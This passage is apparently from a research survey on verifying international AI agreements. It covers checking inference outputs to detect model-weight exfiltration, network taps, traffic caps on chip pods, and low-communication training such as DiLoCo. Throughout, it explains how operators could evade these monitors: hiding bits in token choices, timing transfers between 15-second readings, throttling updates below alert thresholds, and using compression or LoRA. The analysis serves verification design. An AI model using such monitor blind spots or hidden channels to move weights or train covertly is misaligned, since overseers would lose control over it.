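False alarms also add up. At a rate of 1%, 17 million separate checks a day would produce 170,000. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) addresses this with a running total of the evidence against the operator. The verifier can look at the total after every response, and the probability that an honest operator *ever* sets off the alarm stays below a limit chosen in advance. The method quickly caught operators who hid data by ignoring the seed when picking tokens. But some who accounted for the seed, and hid only a few hundredths of a bit in each token,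 escaped detection for at least 250 responses.

### How much the tolerance lets through

When two tokens are close enough for the verifier to accept either, the company can choose between them to encode hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) studies this problem using the same seed-matching approach. It notes that a token that fails verification could carry as much information as a free choice from the whole vocabulary, so the verifier has to limit the size of mismatches as well as their number.

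Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, estimate from that work that about 0.1 bits per token remain available. For a cluster of 200,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, this comes to

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second

which is enough to send out a model of one terabyte in under three days. The 32,000 chips in the earlier example could send the 810-gigabyte model in about 12 days. Both figures are worst cases, in which the chips work at full capacity and the company uses every token to hide data. Still, they are a serious problem for a method meant to stop a secretly trained model from leaving the building.

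The best remedy is to remove the rounding differences. If the operator records the software versions, the random seeds and which requests its chips processed together, a verifier with the same type of hardware can often reproduce an answer bit for bit. Cankaya and colleagues note that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, published software in April 2026 that does this for a large production model with supposedly little loss of speed. The verifier could then require an exact match. Maintaining this for every model and training run would be harder, because a software update can change the order in which the chips add numbers.

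Even then, some information could escape. A company can encode a few bits by choosing when to cut off an answer, then blame a hardware failure. Cankaya roughly estimates that a well-controlled outside connection could leak about 100 bits per second, though this still needs testing against real traffic. At that rate, sending out the 810-gigabyte model would take about 2,000 years, but sending out a page of text would take about four minutes. A verifier could therefore certify that no large model had left the data centre, but couldn't rule out that a secretly trained model had sent out a short research result.

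### What the method demands of the operator

The extra chips are the smallest expense. Re-running 0.1% of the work of 32,000 chips takes at most about 32 chips, and fewer if the cluster processes whole answers at once. Storing the traffic is a larger task. At Cankaya's rate of 250 bytes per token, those 32,000 chips would produce about a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of outgoing traffic a day, and the company would have to keep it for as long as the verifier could ask for it. Cankaya and colleagues still expect storage to be a negligible share of a data centre's cost.

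Access is more difficult. Karvonen and colleagues' method needs the model's weights, which are among a developer's most valuable secrets, and the cluster also has to process real customers' requests. A company would hesitate to send either to a site a rival government controlled. But the verifier couldn't rely on a site the company controlled, because the company could make every comparison succeed. The taps raise the same problem on a smaller scale, since whoever builds them could use them to steal data or falsify the record.

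### Designs for parties that do not trust each other

For the taps, Cankaya and colleagues propose a *Secure Gateway Device* that contains no processor both sides have to trust. The verifier supplies the part that computes the hashes. An optical splitter on the fibre that carries the hashes out gives the company a copy of the output, which it can check against hashes it computes itself to confirm that nothing else is leaving. A splitter has no electronics in which to hide a function, so it is far easier to inspect than a chip.

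The device also has to stop the company from hiding messages in how its traffic is packaged. Network packets contain numbers that computers normally choose at random, and the company could choose them to spell out data. The device replaces them with random numbers that neither side controls. To generate these, each side commits to a secret number before either reveals one, and the device combines the two. It also holds packets briefly and releases them on a fixed schedule, so that their timing carries less information. The design doesn't limit what the company can send in, because customers' requests are too varied to predict. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, but so far they have only simulated parts of it in software.

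*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* lists three ways to re-run the work confidentially. The company can re-run it inside an enclosure that the verifier controls, or the verifier can re-run it inside an enclosure that the company controls. The third way is a *zero-knowledge proof*, which proves mathematically that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about it.

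Cankaya's system overview, a working draft from MIRI, develops the idea of an enclosure at the company's own site. Fast AI chips are too complex for anyone to be sure that they contain no hidden functions, so each side would pair them with a very simple device of its own. The device gives the chips the recorded input but withholds the recorded output, so compromised chips can't fake a match. Both sides run the test separately and compare results, and only a short report in an agreed format leaves the enclosure. *Catching misreporting about ML hardware use, Part III*, also by Cankaya, describes a related arrangement in which an isolated copy of the company's own system re-runs the work, with taps to control what it receives.

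Zero-knowledge proofs would make the enclosure unnecessary, but they are slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. The delay matters less if the verifier requires proofs for only a sample of outputs. By the calculation in Cankaya's system overview, 100 chips could produce about 11,000 such proofs a day. If none failed, the verifier could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of outputs were false. Proofs for frontier models would take much longer.

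### From design to hardware

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, published after the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026, describes a first attempt to combine network taps with Karvonen and colleagues' method. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building the pilot on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips. The announcement gives no test results. A rack is large enough to show whether taps, hashes and re-runs work together, but too small to test the sampling of traffic between thousands of chips.

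Amodo also grades the field's progress in a regular status report. According to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*, Amodo found significant progress on the algorithms but rated the security of the re-running servers, tap installation and physical protection of the equipment as not on track. Lucid Computing is setting up H100 servers in a research cluster where a government-funded team will try to defeat verification methods and publish its results, including failures. According to Amodo's grades, nobody has yet started this kind of adversarial testing on recomputation.

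## Limits on network traffic between groups of chips

A verifier can also hinder large training runs without reading the traffic, by limiting how much data can enter or leave a group of chips in a given time. This *traffic cap*, also called an interconnect or bandwidth limit, works because copies of a model need to exchange gradients only during training. Under a low cap, the company in the example could keep answering customers, but its groups of chips could no longer train one model together at a useful speed.

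### How much data training and inference move

Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the difference for DeepSeek-R1, a language model with 671 billion parameters. Suppose several groups of chips each hold a copy of the model and train it together. At two bytes per entry, a gradient takes up 1.34 terabytes. In each training step, a group sends out its own gradient and receives the combined one. If a step takes ten seconds, the average traffic across the group's boundary is

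2 × 1.34 × 10^12 bytes ÷ 10 seconds ≈ 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second

or about 270 gigabytes per second.

During inference, only customers' requests and the model's answers have to cross the boundary. Sarbakysh and Moskvin take 10,000 tokens per second as a generous figure for what one chip can process with this model, and allow two bytes per token. A group of 72 chips then needs

72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second

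or 1.4 megabytes per second. Training needs nearly 190,000 times as much.

Both figures are rough. The training figure falls if the groups exchange gradients less often, so a developer who lets each group work for 100 seconds between exchanges needs a tenth of the traffic.

The inference figure depends on how the operator packages the text. Cankaya estimated 250 bytes per token for network taps, most of it formatting. At that size, the 72 chips could produce up to 180 megabytes per second, and training would need only about 1,500 times as much. An operator under a tight cap would have to bundle many tokens into each packet or have a server outside the boundary add the formatting.

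### From Fixed Set to a limit in numbers

Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, introduced the idea in 2024 as the *Fixed Set*, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. A Fixed Set is a small group of chips that have fast links to one another but are hard to connect to other chips. Its buyer could run models on it but would struggle to combine thousands of sets into a training cluster. The Techno-Industrial Policy Playbook's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* lists Fixed Sets and restricted bandwidth among the ways to make exported chips less useful for prohibited purposes.

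Later in 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposed putting the restriction in the network equipment around the chips instead of in the chips themselves. Operators could then apply it to chips they already own, but inspectors would need access to the building. The restriction would also be easy to remove, whereas a limit built into the chips would be harder to reverse. Easy removal would help if governments later decide that large training runs are safe, but it would also let a government leave the agreement and quickly restore the fast connections.

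Scher and Thiergart worked out a tentative cap for pods of 128 H100 chips, using Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama model. A pod training this model processes about 131,000 tokens in each 6.2-second step. It then has to send an 810-gigabyte gradient and receive another, so it needs about 131 gigabytes per second in each direction.

The estimate for inference scales up Meta's results from 16 chips, which together could read about 5,000 tokens of customers' prompts per second. At that rate, 128 chips could read 40,000. Each token takes 17 bits, enough to give every token in the model's vocabulary its own number, so the prompts need 85 kilobytes per second. Writing answers is slower and needs only about 17 kilobytes per second in the other direction. Training therefore needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference.

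A cap far below 131 gigabytes per second would still allow inference, and Scher and Thiergart wanted one low enough to stop developers who had learned to train with less communication. They assumed that such a developer could exchange gradients a hundredth as often and compress them to a hundredth of their size, so the pod would need only 13.1 megabytes per second. They suggested a cap of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second in each direction, which would make even this kind of training about 100 times slower. A run that would otherwise take three months would take about 25 years.

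They also considered an operator who splits one extremely deep model across 128 pods, each holding about as many layers as the whole Llama model. The pods would then pass on intermediate results for every token instead of gradients. If each token's results are 5,000 two-byte numbers, a cap of 125 kilobytes per second lets through the results for 12.5 tokens per second. Even if compression raised this rate 100-fold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than Meta's, which processed 2.6 million tokens per second.

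The suggested cap leaves little room for honest inference. It is only about 50% higher than the 85 kilobytes per second that Scher and Thiergart calculated inference would need. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give a figure of 10,000 tokens per second per chip for newer equipment running a model that uses only part of its parameters for each token. At that speed, 128 chips would need about 2.6 megabytes per second, 20 times the cap. If the verifier raised the cap to that level, the low-communication run in the calculation would be only about five times slower than without a cap, instead of 100 times. Newer chips would also finish training steps sooner and need more bandwidth, which would restore some of the slowdown. Scher and Thiergart present their number as an illustration, and a real agreement would have to revise it as chips and models changed.

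### Where the cap can sit

Software on each node is the cheapest option. A small program reads the node's network counters and reports them to the verifier, and another can slow the traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that simple versions take a couple of person-weeks to deploy and need no new hardware.

A cap can also run on a *data processing unit* (DPU), a network device with its own processor. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Amodo, the engineering firm that is testing network taps, built a prototype in 2026 that uses DPUs to limit the bandwidth of individual server trays (servers that slide into a rack).

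The wiring of the tray determines whether such a cap can limit training. NVIDIA's *Appendix B* describes racks of 72 GB300 GPUs in 18 trays. Each tray has one DPU, which handles management and storage traffic, and four separate network cards, which connect the tray's GPUs to other racks. Gradients would normally travel through those cards, so a cap on the DPU alone would not limit them. In the newer Vera Rubin tray, according to NVIDIA, the DPU for the first time controls all network traffic to and from the node. According to ServeTheHome, each Vera Rubin tray needs 7 terabits per second, almost 900,000 times what a cap of 1 megabyte per second would allow.

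Even a complete cap on a tray's network traffic would not isolate the tray from the rest of its rack, because the rack's GPUs also have direct connections to each other that bypass the network cards. In a GB300 rack, these connections carry a total of 130 terabytes per second, according to NVIDIA's *System Hardware & Components*. Capping every tray's network traffic therefore makes the whole rack a pod of 72 chips, a practical size for inference.

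A DPU suits a cloud provider that wants to restrict its customers, because the provider controls it and the customers don't. If the provider itself is under suspicion, the verifier needs proof of which software the DPU is running.

The third possibility is a separate device at the edge of the pod. Scher and Thiergart describe network equipment with a physical switch that has only two settings, such as 1 megabit per second for inference and 400 gigabits per second for exceptional transfers. Inspectors and security cameras can check the setting without access to the operator's models, data or programs. Inspectors would also need to check that nobody had tampered with the approved cables. Scher and Thiergart suggest enclosing each pod in a Faraday cage, which blocks radio signals, because a hidden transmitter as fast as a 5G phone could carry enough data for some kinds of training. They expect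 engineers could have such a system ready in less than two years. Lucid Computing, which has its own design for capped pods, thinks this approach would be simpler to deploy than full recomputation and would raise fewer security concerns.

In all three places, the equipment can either raise an alert or enforce a hard limit. With an *alert*, the verifier learns that traffic has exceeded a threshold, and somebody then has to find out why. By that time the gradients may already have arrived. A *hard limit* delays the excess data, so it slows down training whether or not anyone investigates. For an honest operator, an alert threshold that is too low leads to unnecessary investigations, and a hard limit that is too low makes customers wait for their answers.

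### A test with four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a software version in July 2026 on two nodes, each with two NVIDIA A100 chips, joined by an ordinary network connection. For training, they fine-tuned all the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a smaller model of a different design across all four chips. For inference, they ran models that produce text, images and short videos.

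| Work | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Training | 2–3 gigabytes per second on average |
| Text | About 10 kilobytes per second |
| Images, one request every two seconds | Up to about 700 kilobytes per second |
| Short videos | Less than 1 megabyte per second, with longer gaps between bursts than for images |

Training produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as text. This ratio is close to the one calculated for DeepSeek-R1, but the agreement is partly a coincidence. The training software divided the model's parameters among all four chips, so the nodes had to exchange parameters as well as gradients. A developer trying to keep traffic low would choose a different arrangement. The inference tests used far fewer requests than a commercial service receives.

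The test was also simpler than some commercial inference because its text model, with 70 billion parameters, fitted inside one node. A cap around each node would block inference with a larger model divided among several nodes, so the boundary has to enclose all the chips that share a copy of the model.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose their thresholds mainly by comparing graphs of the traffic. They propose alerts for traffic above 1 megabyte per second and for more than 2 gigabytes in an hour. These alerts also caught a training run that exchanged updates only every 500 steps. If the verifier wants a hard limit, they suggest 1 megabyte per second, which is eight times the 1 megabit per second that Scher and Thiergart calculated. The higher limit would still severely obstruct ordinary training, because a gradient for the 8-billion-parameter model is 16 gigabytes and would take almost four and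 a half hours to cross the link.

### Thresholds for larger pods

The thresholds fit the workloads in the test but would cause problems in a working data centre. A node generating images continuously at 700 kilobytes per second would send about 2.5 gigabytes in an hour and set off the volume alert after 48 minutes, without ever exceeding the hard limit. The volume alert's threshold of two gigabytes an hour is an average of only about 560 kilobytes per second, so it is stricter than the hard limit for any steady workload.

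Text would also become a problem in a larger pod. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that 72 chips running DeepSeek-R1 need 1.4 megabytes per second, so an honest operator would exceed the hard limit just by keeping the chips busy.

A larger pod needs a higher cap, but multiplying the cap from the test by the increase in chips would allow too much traffic. One megabyte per second for a node with two chips would become 36 megabytes per second for a pod of 72, almost three times the 13.1 megabytes per second at which, on Scher and Thiergart's assumptions, a pod could take part in low-communication training. It is better to start from the traffic that the permitted work requires. For text, the DeepSeek-R1 example requires about 20 kilobytes per second for each chip, or 1.4 megabytes per second for the pod.

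Images are harder to accommodate. The test used 700 kilobytes per second at one request every two seconds, or about 1.4 megabytes per image. A pod generating ten such images a second would need 14 megabytes per second, again more than the low-communication training run in Scher and Thiergart's calculation. Better compression would help, but a cap high enough for a busy image service could leave room for training.

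Scher and Thiergart suggest restricting most pods to text and more closely supervising the few that generate images or video. They also recommend separate caps for incoming and outgoing data. A model that takes in images but outputs only text needs a high incoming cap, but its outgoing cap can stay low. The low outgoing cap would still obstruct training, because every pod in a training run has to send its results to the others.

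Sarbakysh and Moskvin would let the verifier propose a standard cap and allow an operator with unusual needs to negotiate a higher one. A company that planned to cheat would have reason to declare an image service, so the verifier would need evidence that the service existed and was as busy as claimed. Sarbakysh and Moskvin would prefer to calculate the right cap for a workload without running it first, but they have not developed a way to do so.

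### Getting the model into the pod

Before a pod can answer requests, its chips have to load the model. Loading the 810-gigabyte Llama model would take 75 days at 125 kilobytes per second and more than nine days at 1 megabyte per second. In Sarbakysh and Moskvin's test, loading a model also pushed an otherwise permitted workload above the limit.

One of their suggestions is to measure total traffic over a longer period, so that a short burst doesn't count as a violation. This does not work with their own volume threshold of 2 gigabytes an hour, because loading the Llama model would use up the allowance for almost 17 days. The verifier would need a specific exception for loading.

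The physical switch that Scher and Thiergart propose would provide such an exception. An operator could turn it to the fast setting once every 48 hours, for example. At 400 gigabits per second, the Llama model would load in about 16 seconds. But if the switch stayed on the fast setting for an hour, the pod could transfer 180 terabytes each way, enough for more than 200 exchanges of gradients. An agreement would therefore need to limit the length of these periods as well as their frequency.

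Limiting traffic by direction provides another safeguard. Sarbakysh and Moskvin point out that loading a model only brings data into a pod, whereas training across pods also requires sending data out. Network equipment could temporarily lift the cap on incoming traffic while keeping the outgoing cap in force. The pods would then have no quick way to exchange training updates, even during a long loading period.

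Alternatively, the operator could first send the model to a server that the verifier trusts. The server would confirm that the agreement allows this model and pass it on to the pod. This would prevent the operator from using the exception to load new versions of a secretly trained model. But the server would hold the developer's weights, so it would raise the same questions about who can access them as the trusted cluster that re-runs declared work.

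### Short bursts and false readings

Sarbakysh and Moskvin's monitor records traffic every 15 seconds, but the connection between their two nodes could carry the 16-gigabyte gradient in about 1.3 seconds. Their alert on transfer speed triggers only if traffic is above 1 megabyte per second at the end of a 15-second interval, so an operator could avoid the alert by timing the exchanges to fall between readings.

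The volume alert closes most of this gap, because the network counters add up all the data regardless of when it passes. For this reason, Sarbakysh and Moskvin consider volume much more reliable than momentary speed. A careful operator could still send just under 2 gigabytes an hour, or about 48 gigabytes a day, without setting off the alert. That is enough for three uncompressed gradients from the 8-billion-parameter model, or many more compressed ones. A hard limit slows the data down as it passes, so it does not depend on when the readings are taken.

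More frequent readings would not make the software version trustworthy, because the operator could still falsify them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say that an average developer could easily spoof their version. They intend it to help companies in one country build confidence, rather than to check on a hostile state.

Under the protocol, the operator has to attest that nobody has altered the readings and that the monitor covers every link between nodes. Secure hardware could support the first claim by signing the readings, but a signature can't show that there are no unmonitored cables. The prototype watches only the main network card and the connections inside each server, so it would miss traffic on a second card or on the network that administrators use to manage the machines. A verifier would therefore have to inspect the wiring before trusting the cap, whatever device enforced it.

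### Training that a cap does not stop

A cap at the edge of a pod has no effect on training inside it, so a cap on pods of 128 H100 chips would strongly hinder frontier training but do little to prevent smaller runs. At the speed Scher and Thiergart assume, a pod of that size performs about 5 × 10^16 operations per second. It would need about 62 years for a run of 10^26 operations, but only about seven and a half months for 10^24, the limit in the agreement Scher and colleagues propose. A run of 10^22 operations, which would need approval under that agreement, would take a little over two days.

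Smaller pods would lengthen these times but also restrict inference. Scher and Thiergart note that governments could use this restriction deliberately. Four-chip pods with slow connections between them could not run the largest models efficiently, so their owner could show that it was not using such models.

Some kinds of training may also produce too little traffic for the cap to slow them down. Sarbakysh and Moskvin name LoRA, which changes only a small set of parameters, and reinforcement learning, in which most of the work is inference. Similarly, Scher and Thiergart anticipated in 2024 that if developers spent most of their computing power on generating text for a model to learn from, a cap would slow down only the brief updates afterwards. Sarbakysh and Moskvin's experiment tested neither LoRA nor reinforcement learning, so its results apply mainly to training that changes all of a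 model's parameters.

A cap also doesn't reveal which model a pod is running. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that measures such as the share of computing power used for training are too coarse to detect secret AI development. This objection matters most for agreements that also restrict what finished models may do. If the agreement only forbids new large pre-training runs, the verifier doesn't need to know which model is serving customers.

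### Outbound limits that protect model weights

AI companies have their own reason to limit traffic, which is to prevent theft of their models. A thief has to move hundreds of gigabytes out of the data centre, while answers to customers need very little bandwidth. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, outbound limits are part of the ASL-3 security measures that Anthropic introduced in 2025 for its more capable models. This is evidence that a developer can restrict outgoing traffic and still serve customers.

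However, an outbound limit usually applies to a whole data centre rather than between groups of chips inside it, so those chips can exchange gradients freely. It also has to be stricter. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a connection that needs ten hours to transfer a full set of parameters. A delay that long between exchanges might discourage training across pods, but it would not deter someone stealing a finished model.

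Compression also helps a thief more than it helps pods that are training a model together. Scher and Thiergart cite preliminary work suggesting that about one bit per parameter may be enough to steal a model. At that rate, the Llama model would shrink from 810 gigabytes to about 51, and the thief could repair the damage with some further training. Pods that compressed their updates this heavily would have to repeat such repairs throughout the run, losing much of the time they hoped to save by working together.

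Caps on individual pods do not protect the weights either. The 32,000 chips in the earlier example would form 250 pods of 128 chips. If every pod sent data at the permitted 125 kilobytes per second, the data centre could send about 31 megabytes per second, enough to send out the uncompressed Llama model in a little over seven hours. To prevent both secret training and theft, the company would need a cap on each pod and a separate, much tighter cap on the building's connection to the outside.

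## Training that needs little communication

A traffic cap hinders training only to the extent that copies of a model need to exchange data during training. Epoch AI calculates that training a 671-billion-parameter model over typical internet connections would take 5,000 years if the copies exchanged data at every step, as is usual. *Low-communication training* reduces the traffic by letting each group of chips work alone for many steps between exchanges. Its developers mostly want to pool chips in different places, but the same methods would help an operator train under a cap.

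### How DiLoCo works

The best-known method comes from Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a name that stands for "distributed low-communication". Suppose several pods train one model together. Each starts with an identical copy and receives its own share of the data. The pods then repeat three stages:

1. *Local steps.* Each pod trains its own copy for a fixed number of steps, such as 500, without contacting the others. The copies gradually drift apart.
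2. *Averaged difference.* Each pod subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The pods exchange these differences and calculate their average.
3. *Outer update.* The pods use the averaged difference to correct the parameters they all started with, and every pod continues from the result.

In its simplest form, the outer update is

new shared parameters = old shared parameters − (outer step size × averaged difference)

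Suppose one parameter starts at 2.00, and two pods end their local steps at 1.90 and 1.96. The differences are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. With an outer step size of 1, the new shared value is 1.93, the average of the two copies. Douillard and colleagues got much better models by adding *momentum*, which includes part of the earlier outer updates in each new one. A parameter that keeps moving in the same direction then moves further each time.

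The difference has one entry per parameter, so a single exchange is as large as an exchange of gradients. DiLoCo communicates less because it makes these exchanges less often. In the original tests with eight groups of chips, it performed as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less.

A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, also reduces the peaks in traffic by dividing the parameters into fragments and exchanging them at different times, while the chips continue to train. A verifier would then see steady, light traffic instead of occasional bursts. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, also lets the groups run at different speeds. A central program combines the fragments that have arrived without waiting for the rest, so a broken chip in one group no longer stops the others.

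Developers can also compress each exchange. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes training a 72-billion-parameter model with a method in which each participant divides its differences into blocks of 4,096 numbers and sends only the 64 largest from each block. Each number sent takes 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, so a block needs 896 bits. Sending the whole block at two bytes per number would take 65,536 bits, or 73 times as many. The paper gives the compression as 146-fold, which corresponds to a comparison with four-byte numbers. The participant saves what it left out and adds most of it to its next set of differences, so most of the information is delayed rather than lost.

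### How far it has come

Covenant-72B is the strongest public evidence that these methods work on large models. Participants trained it on about 1.1 trillion tokens over ordinary internet connections. Each contributed at least eight NVIDIA B200 chips, and up to 20 participants took part in each exchange. They trained for 20 minutes (30 local steps) at a time and then spent an average of 70 seconds on the exchange, so the chips were computing about 94.5% of the time.

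Together, the two savings cut Covenant-72B's traffic by a factor of about 2,200 (30 × 73) compared with exchanging two-byte gradients at every step. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart based their suggested cap on a 10,000-fold reduction. The best-documented large run is therefore still short of the reduction they planned for, but within a factor of five.

The loss of quality appears to be small, but it is hard to measure at this size. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Covenant-72B scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters. On two tests of common sense, it scored about four points lower than the Meta model. Meta used nearly twice as much text, and the developers used different data and training recipes, so the scores don't isolate the effect of communicating less.

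Google's experiments are better controlled but smaller. Google compared Decoupled DiLoCo with ordinary training on models of up to 9 billion parameters and found similar quality at every size. A 5-billion-parameter model trained with Decoupled DiLoCo on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8% on text tests and used about a hundredth of the bandwidth of its ordinarily trained counterpart, which averaged 70.1%. Google DeepMind (2026) also reports training a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over connections of 2–5 gigabits per second.

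Claims for larger models have weaker support. Import AI (2025) describes DiLoCoX, a variant whose developers say it can pre-train a 107-billion-parameter model on clusters with slow connections. 0G, the company behind it, presents it as a demonstration of a training system, whereas Covenant-72B is a finished model that anyone can download. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* announces a training run at the scale of 100 billion parameters. TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* says the run used 48 A100 chips in five data centres and reached about 65% of the speed of centralised training. Both accounts of the run are promotional. Orion-100B divides each copy of the model between participants. *Agora* (2026) does the same with an 8.6-billion-parameter model, which 330 contributors trained over 40 days, mostly on consumer GPUs.

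Even Covenant-72B is far from the frontier. It took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, roughly half the 10^24 limit in the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose and a two-hundredth of the 10^26 threshold in the former American order. But the methods are still improving. In November, *SPICE* (2026) reported that when bandwidth is limited, groups learn better if they send fewer numbers to more of the other groups.

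### A run that the alert caught

Sarbakysh and Moskvin included DiLoCo in their July 2026 test of traffic limits. They trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on two nodes that exchanged weight differences once every 500 steps. Total traffic between the nodes fell from over 10 terabytes in the ordinary run to about 100 gigabytes. The link was idle most of the time, with occasional bursts of 0.15–0.20 gigabytes per second, compared with a constant 2 gigabytes per second in the ordinary run.

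The bursts made the run detectable because they were at least 150 times the alert threshold of 1 megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin conclude that their mechanism withstands basic attempts at evasion, including DiLoCo.

This evidence applies to an operator who uses DiLoCo in its original form and doesn't adapt it to the alert. An operator who knew the threshold could send the same data more slowly. At 1 megabyte per second, 100 gigabytes takes about 28 hours. Staying below the other alert, which is triggered by more than 2 gigabytes in an hour, would take about 50 hours. The relative slowdown is large, because the ordinary run would exchange its 10 terabytes in about an hour and a half. But a delay of a day or two is unlikely to stop someone who wants the model.

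Compression would remove most of that delay. If the method used for Covenant-72B worked equally well here, it would shrink the 100 gigabytes to about 1.4 gigabytes. Sending that much would take 23 minutes at 1 megabyte per second, and it is less than the volume alert allows in an hour. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test compression or Streaming DiLoCo, and they describe their attempt at evasion as naive. For a model of this size, their alerts and hard limit are therefore much weaker than the test suggests.

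### The size of the model and the size of the cap

A cap is more effective against large models because their updates are larger. The time for one pod to send one update is

time = number of parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ cap

The table applies this to the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 671-billion-parameter model the size of DeepSeek-R1. The caps are the 125 kilobytes (1 megabit) per second that Scher and Thiergart suggested, the 1 megabyte per second from the July test, and 125 megabytes (1 gigabit) per second. Compression makes the updates 73 times smaller, as in Covenant-72B.

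| Update | Size | At 125 kilobytes/s | At 1 megabyte/s | At 125 megabytes/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 16 gigabytes | 1.5 days | 4.4 hours | 2 minutes |
| The same, compressed | 0.22 gigabytes | 29 minutes | 4 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 671 billion parameters | 1.34 terabytes | 124 days | 15.5 days | 3 hours |
| The same, compressed | 18 gigabytes | 1.7 days | 5 hours | 2.5 minutes |

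How much this slows training depends on how long the pods work between exchanges. At ten seconds per step, 500 local steps take 83 minutes. If a pod can send one update while it works on the next, training slows down only when sending takes longer than those 83 minutes. For the large model without compression, a cap of 1 megabyte per second makes training about 270 times slower, but a cap of 125 megabytes per second makes it only about twice as slow. A cap far below the hundreds of gigabytes per second used in ordinary training can therefore be almost useless against DiLoCo.

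Compression also helps at the lower cap of 1 megabyte per second, where sending the large model's compressed update takes 5 hours. Training would be only about four times slower, and the operator could wait that long, which is not possible with a slowdown of 270 times.

Nobody has yet shown that a model of this size learns well with both 500 local steps and such heavy compression. Lidin and colleagues used 30 local steps and note that exchanging updates only every 100 steps, as an earlier project did, lowers quality. With 30 steps, the same compression leaves training about 60 times slower under the cap. In practice, a cap of 1 megabyte per second would therefore slow training of the largest open models by a factor of somewhere between four and 60. The factor would be four if developers can combine the best results so far, and 60 if they use settings that have worked for a model a ninth of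 the size.

Each pod must also receive the others' updates. In Covenant-72B, every participant downloads everyone else's, so incoming traffic grows with the number of participants, although a central server could combine the updates first. A tight cap on incoming data would slow such a run further.

The verifier can lower the cap as compression improves, but the cap still has to leave enough bandwidth for inference, and a busy pod of 72 chips can already need more than 1 megabyte per second. If developers learn to train with a tenth of the traffic, lowering the cap by the same factor would make customers wait.

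### Reinforcement learning and LoRA

DiLoCo reduces the traffic of pre-training. Some other kinds of training produced little traffic to begin with.

Because reinforcement learning is mostly inference, most of it can run in separate pods that exchange only text. Some people who work on verification therefore argue that caps alone may slow reinforcement learning only a little. No published test has measured the effect. Sarbakysh and Moskvin say future work should examine whether reinforcement learning under a cap could still make a model significantly more capable.

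Reinforcement learning on a language model normally starts from an existing model. A cap on network traffic could therefore hinder secret pre-training of a new base model but do little to stop an operator from improving a model it was allowed to keep. This would be a gap in the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, which also prohibits fine-tuning above 10^23 operations.

LoRA reduces traffic by training fewer numbers. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers. A table with 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, for example, contains about 67 million. LoRA leaves such a table unchanged and trains two thin tables, which are multiplied together to produce a correction that is added to the original. If the thin tables measure 8,192 by 16 and 16 by 8,192, they contain about 262,000 numbers in total, 1/256 as many as the original. Pods that train together need to exchange updates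 only for the thin tables.

If the same ratio held throughout a 72-billion-parameter model, the gradient would shrink from about 144 gigabytes to less than 0.6, which would take under ten minutes to send at 1 megabyte per second. Exchanging updates every 500 steps would then probably hide the traffic among customers' requests. Developers normally use LoRA to adapt a finished model, and its thin tables limit how much the model can change. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether a form of LoRA could work for pre-training, which would be a more serious problem for traffic caps.

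### Research inside a single pod

A cap does not affect training runs that fit in one pod. These runs are too small to produce a frontier model, but they can produce the ideas that make the next one cheaper or better. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an analysis of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Developers had worked out around half of them with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide, or about 10^21 operations in total.

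At the speed that Scher and Thiergart assume, a pod of 128 H100s could complete a project of 10^21 operations in about five and a half hours. The 250 pods in the earlier example could complete about a thousand such projects a day without exchanging any data. The company could therefore do a great deal of AI research even if the cap worked perfectly.

The cap would make it harder to find out which ideas matter. Scher notes that many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large ones, and that the benefits of several of the most important innovations depend on scale. Researchers would eventually have to test promising ideas in runs that need many pods, so the cap would slow the later stages of research more than the early ones.

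Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify restrictions on the research itself. Five concern declared chips. Inspectors could monitor chips for prohibited experiments, review training runs for new methods, check training data for prohibited improvements, examine what models write during inference, or restrict chips to approved models. Others concern people and organisations, such as resident auditors, protected channels for whistleblowers and AI systems that check a company's code. Most of these intrude much further into a company's work than a traffic cap does, and Scher warns that some are not ready to use and others may prove undesirable.

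Scher also suggests that an agreement might prohibit research into decentralised training, because such research would weaken the verification system. A ban could help protect a cap by slowing further advances, but the methods behind Covenant-72B are already public and would remain available.

### Training spread over unregistered sites

An operator could also train on small groups of chips outside the monitored data centres. The agreement that Scher and colleagues propose requires registration only for clusters above 16 H100s. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the agreement's original text counted chips as one cluster if they were in the same place, if the connections between their servers carried more than 25 gigabits per second in total, or if they worked together over a network.

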